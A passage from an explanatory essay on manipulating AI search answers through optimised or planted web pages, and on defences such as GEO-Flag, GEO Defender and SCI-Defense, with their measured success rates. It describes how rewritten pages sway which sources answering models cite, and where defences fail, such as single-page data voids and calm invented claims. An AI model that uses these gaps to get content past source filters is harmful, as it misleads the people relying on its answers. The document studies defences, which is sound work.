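A little probability shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the chance that one source is wrong, *n* the number of pages that agree, and *c* the chance that they all go back to the same origin. If the pages otherwise make their errors independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is

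$$P(\text{all wrong}) = c\,e + (1 - c)\,e^n$$

Suppose that a source is wrong 10% of the time and three pages agree. If the pages are known to be independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If there is an even chance that they share an origin, it is about 5%. Adding more pages hardly helps, because pages that share an origin are all wrong 10% of the time, however many there are.

A test of independence would therefore have to identify who wrote or paid for each page, and where its author got the information. Shared owners, identical passages and links back to one early article are useful clues. But owners can hide their names, sellers pay for articles in private, and an AI model can reword a press release so that no two copies share a sentence. The test would also have to detect when a page repeats a claim to reject it. Otherwise the BBC's report on the hoax would count as a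 second source for Germain's title.

Rating sources by accountability looks more feasible. Chu and colleagues had language models sort 1,653 links into three groups: official or strongly accountable sources, other sources with editorial control, and sources with little accountability, such as user-written pages. The best model agreed with the human labels 84.75% of the time, at an estimated cost of $3.72. The two people who did most of the labelling agreed with each other 80.39% of the time. However, the model recognised only 71% of the sources in the least accountable group, so a warning based on its ratings would miss more than a quarter of the links that most need one.

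If nearly every answer to a rare question carries the same warning, people will probably stop reading it, much as they ignore cookie notices.

### Detecting optimised pages

GEO-Flag uses a page's text to estimate whether someone has edited the page to appeal to AI search. A company could run it when indexing a page or just after retrieving it.

Chu and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,200 items from 400 queries about health, finance, technology and travel. Of these, 1,200 are unoptimised pages: old pages by human writers, the same pages with grammar corrected by AI, and articles written by AI. The other 2,000 were optimised using eight methods, most of them automated, though one uses human editors.

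Existing detectors often confused optimisation with AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, wrongly flagged unoptimised pages 77 percentage points more often when AI had written them. To correct this, the group trained its own detector on pairs of pages. If *z* is the detector's score, the training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \max(0,\ 2 - z_{\text{optimised}} + z_{\text{original}}) + |z_{\text{polished}} - z_{\text{original}}|$$

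averaged over the training examples. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second requires an optimised page to score at least 2 points above its original, and the third penalises any change in score when an AI model has only tidied the language. The detector thus learns to react to the optimisation and ignore ordinary AI editing.

The group then tested it on 281 new pairs of original and optimised pages. It caught 250 of the optimised pages (88.97%) and wrongly flagged three of the originals, so 98.81% of its flags were correct.

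The figure would be lower for real search results, because far fewer than half of the pages are optimised. When the group ran the detector on 10,095 pages from Google and Gemini searches, it flagged 8.9%. If about 9% of pages really are optimised and the error rates stay the same, the detector would correctly flag about 80 of every 1,000 pages and wrongly flag about 10, so about one flag in nine would be wrong.

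Even that is probably optimistic. The originals in the 281 pairs dated from before October 2022, when few web pages were AI-written. On the main benchmark, unoptimised pages were still falsely flagged 10.8 percentage points more often when AI had written them than when people had. A small business that uses a chatbot to write its website would therefore be more likely to be falsely flagged. Light edits and edits made by hand are also harder to detect.

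A more basic difficulty is that detecting optimisation doesn't show whether a page is false. A hospital can add statistics, a summary and clear headings to an accurate page about vaccines, and all of these may make the page look optimised. Guerra and colleagues found that plainly written planted pages did about as well as the rest, so someone filling a data void can leave out the features a detector looks for. Chu and colleagues write that a flag doesn't mean a page is false, and that the tool is meant for transparency and risk analysis rather than automatic blocking.

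### Filtering inside the answer system

Li and colleagues published a defence called GEO Defender in September 2026. It acts both when the system ranks the retrieved pages and when the model chooses which of them to use.

For the ranking stage, they adapted a small open reranker. Each training example contained an original page, a version rewritten by a GEO method and another relevant page. The reranker learned to put both of the unaltered pages above the rewritten one. To keep it from disturbing the rest of the ranking, the training works with the change from the old reranker to the new one:

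$$r(d) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d)}, \qquad \pi(d) = \frac{e^{s(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{s(d')}}$$

Here *s*(*d*) is a page's score and π(*d*) is its share of the total across candidates. Training lowers *r* for rewritten pages relative to unaltered ones, and another term keeps *r* similar for the two unaltered pages.

For the writing stage, another model compared cases where the answering model resisted the rewritten page with cases where it used that page or rejected good ones, and used the comparison to write a short set of rules on which sources to trust. The answering model receives these rules with the top five pages, so the method also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. The whole defence needed only 36 training examples.

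The test covered 616 cases and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each case had one rewritten page and nine unaltered ones. The answers cited the rewritten page 50.32% of the time without a defence and 6.20% of the time with GEO Defender. The defence also gave substantial protection against the four rewriting methods, out of seven, that had not appeared in training.

Simpler measures did badly. A filter for unnatural text flagged only 15 of the 616 rewritten pages, along with 252 ordinary ones. A general instruction to watch for manipulated sources only reduced the attacks' average success rate to 46.98%. The instruction had more effect on GPT-5.5, but that model also used fewer of the good pages. With GEO Defender, the answers cited 94.12% as many unaltered pages as they did when no page had been rewritten, compared with 87.80% without a defence.

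These results are good, but they address a different problem from the hot dog page. The rewritten pages kept their original facts, so an "attack" here means that rewriting got an accurate page more attention than it would otherwise have received. Google might reasonably want to prevent that, but the same filter would also demote an honest clinic that hired someone to improve its website.

The test also always gave the model alternatives. If a search returns only one page, its share π is 1 under both rerankers, so *r* = log(1/1) = 0 and the page ranks first whatever its score. A few loosely related pages beside it wouldn't change much, since the model receives five pages. The model could still reject the page under the written rules, but they include a middle category for suspicious pages, which it may use when it can't support an answer without them. In a data void, that exception would cover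 the planted page.

SCI-Defense, an earlier defence, looks for persuasive language. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a listing for a car hose that rose from tenth place to first after text was added about the buyer's needs, the failings of named competitors and why this hose was better. A language model scores each item from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so that sellers can appeal.

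In practice the strongest device decides. If its score *m* is at least 0.65, the item's total is at least

$$0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)$$

and the system flags totals of 0.55 or more. A score of 0.7 gives 0.53 and passes, while 0.8 gives 0.59 and doesn't.

The two defences end up with similar-looking success rates, but they measured different things:

| | GEO Defender | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Web pages | Mostly Amazon listings |
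| The attack succeeds if | The answer cites the page | The item ends in the top three |
| Success without the defence | 50.3% | 57% |
| Success with the defence | 6.2% | 6.7% |

Li and colleagues discuss SCI-Defense as related work but didn't run it on their own test. They object that it protects only one stage of the process. They also describe it as comparing how similar the candidates are. Yu and colleagues have since removed that feature because it made detection worse.

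Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on product listings rewritten with the original GEO methods, which are one of the seven kinds of attack in Li and colleagues' test. It caught 70% of the listings with invented quotations but only 3% of those with invented statistics. This suggests SCI-Defense would do worse than GEO Defender against these methods, though only a test of both on the same pages could settle it.

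SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the attacks it was built for when they were written as step-by-step reasoning, and 96.2% when they were written as reviews. For web pages, the rates fell to 50% and 77%. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts, which would mean 12,000 false flags in a catalogue of a million products. Having a model paraphrase every listing blocked nearly as many attacks, but it pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

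By design, the persuasion judge does not check whether a claim is true, so a calm, factual-sounding page about an invented championship might pass. If the system did flag the page, moving it to the bottom of the list would achieve little because it is the only relevant one. Removing it would work, but the system would then have no source and would have to withhold the answer.

### Checking by users

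These defences still leave some of the work to the reader. In Germain's May article for the BBC, Ray advised people to assume they are being manipulated until the companies have better systems, and to remember that an AI tool gives one confident answer whether it is right or wrong.

Doubting every AI answer equally is sensible as a general attitude, but it doesn't help anyone tell a false answer from a true one. Guerra and colleagues found that sceptical questions kept few planted pages out of the answers. Asking a second AI system may just bring back the same page.

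More specific checks work better. A reader can open the source, ask what its author stands to gain, and look for a record that would have to mention the claim if it were true, like the team roster that exposed Daejon Love. But these checks take time. AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to Germain's article. If each of them spent two minutes a month checking one answer, the checking would take about 83 million hours a month. Most people won't do it, since they click on an overview's sources in about 1% of visits.

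### A new restaurant

Suppose a Georgian restaurant opened last week in a small town. The only online source about it is its own website, which says that it is closed on Mondays and serves the best cheese bread in the county. If somebody asks an AI system whether the restaurant is open on Monday, the correct answer is no.

A new restaurant's website looks a lot like Germain's to a retrieval system. Both are recent pages on sites with few visitors, written by people describing themselves, and no other page confirms or contradicts them. A rule requiring two independent sources would have stopped the hot dog ranking, but it would also suppress the restaurant's opening hours. The restaurant would be missing from AI answers when it most needs customers, until a newspaper or a customer wrote about it.

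The owner could create a Google Business Profile, which PPC Land describes as a main source of data for Gemini, Search and Maps. But the owner supplies that information too, so the profile would not add an independent source. Google could also phone the restaurant, as it has done automatically with small businesses since July 2025 to check details such as prices and waiting times. A call would show that somebody answers at the restaurant, but the opening hours would still come from the owner.

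Relying on the owner's word is fine for opening hours, because nobody knows them better. PPC Land reports that a village bakery had to deny a closing date that an AI Overview got wrong.

One way to choose a rule is to compare the benefit of a true answer, *g*, with the harm of a false one, *h*. If *p* is the probability that the source is right, showing the answer does more good than harm when

$$p\,g > (1 - p)\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{h}{g + h}$$

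Suppose that 99% of such pages are accurate. If a wasted trip to a closed restaurant is five times as bad as a correct answer is good, the threshold is 83% and the system should answer. If false reassurance about a children's supplement is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 99.9% and it should not. Requiring two sources for everything ignores this difference. (By the same reasoning, the hot dog ranking would probably pass, since hardly anyone would suffer from believing it.)

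A system could instead accept people's word about their own affairs but not their rankings of themselves. That would allow the opening hours and reject both the best cheese bread and the hot dog title. It would also let through some of the false claims that did most to help a deception:

| Rule | Hot dog ranking | Restaurant's hours | Love's place on the 49ers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require two independent sources | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
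| Accept facts about oneself, but not rankings | Withheld | Shown | Shown |
| Show everything, but name the source | Shown with its source | Shown with its source | Shown with its source |

Naming the source in the sentence itself seems the best compromise for low-stakes questions. "According to its own website, the restaurant is closed on Mondays" does the owner no harm and is just as useful to a customer. Love would have had much less use for a screenshot that read "According to his own social media posts, Love plays for the 49ers."
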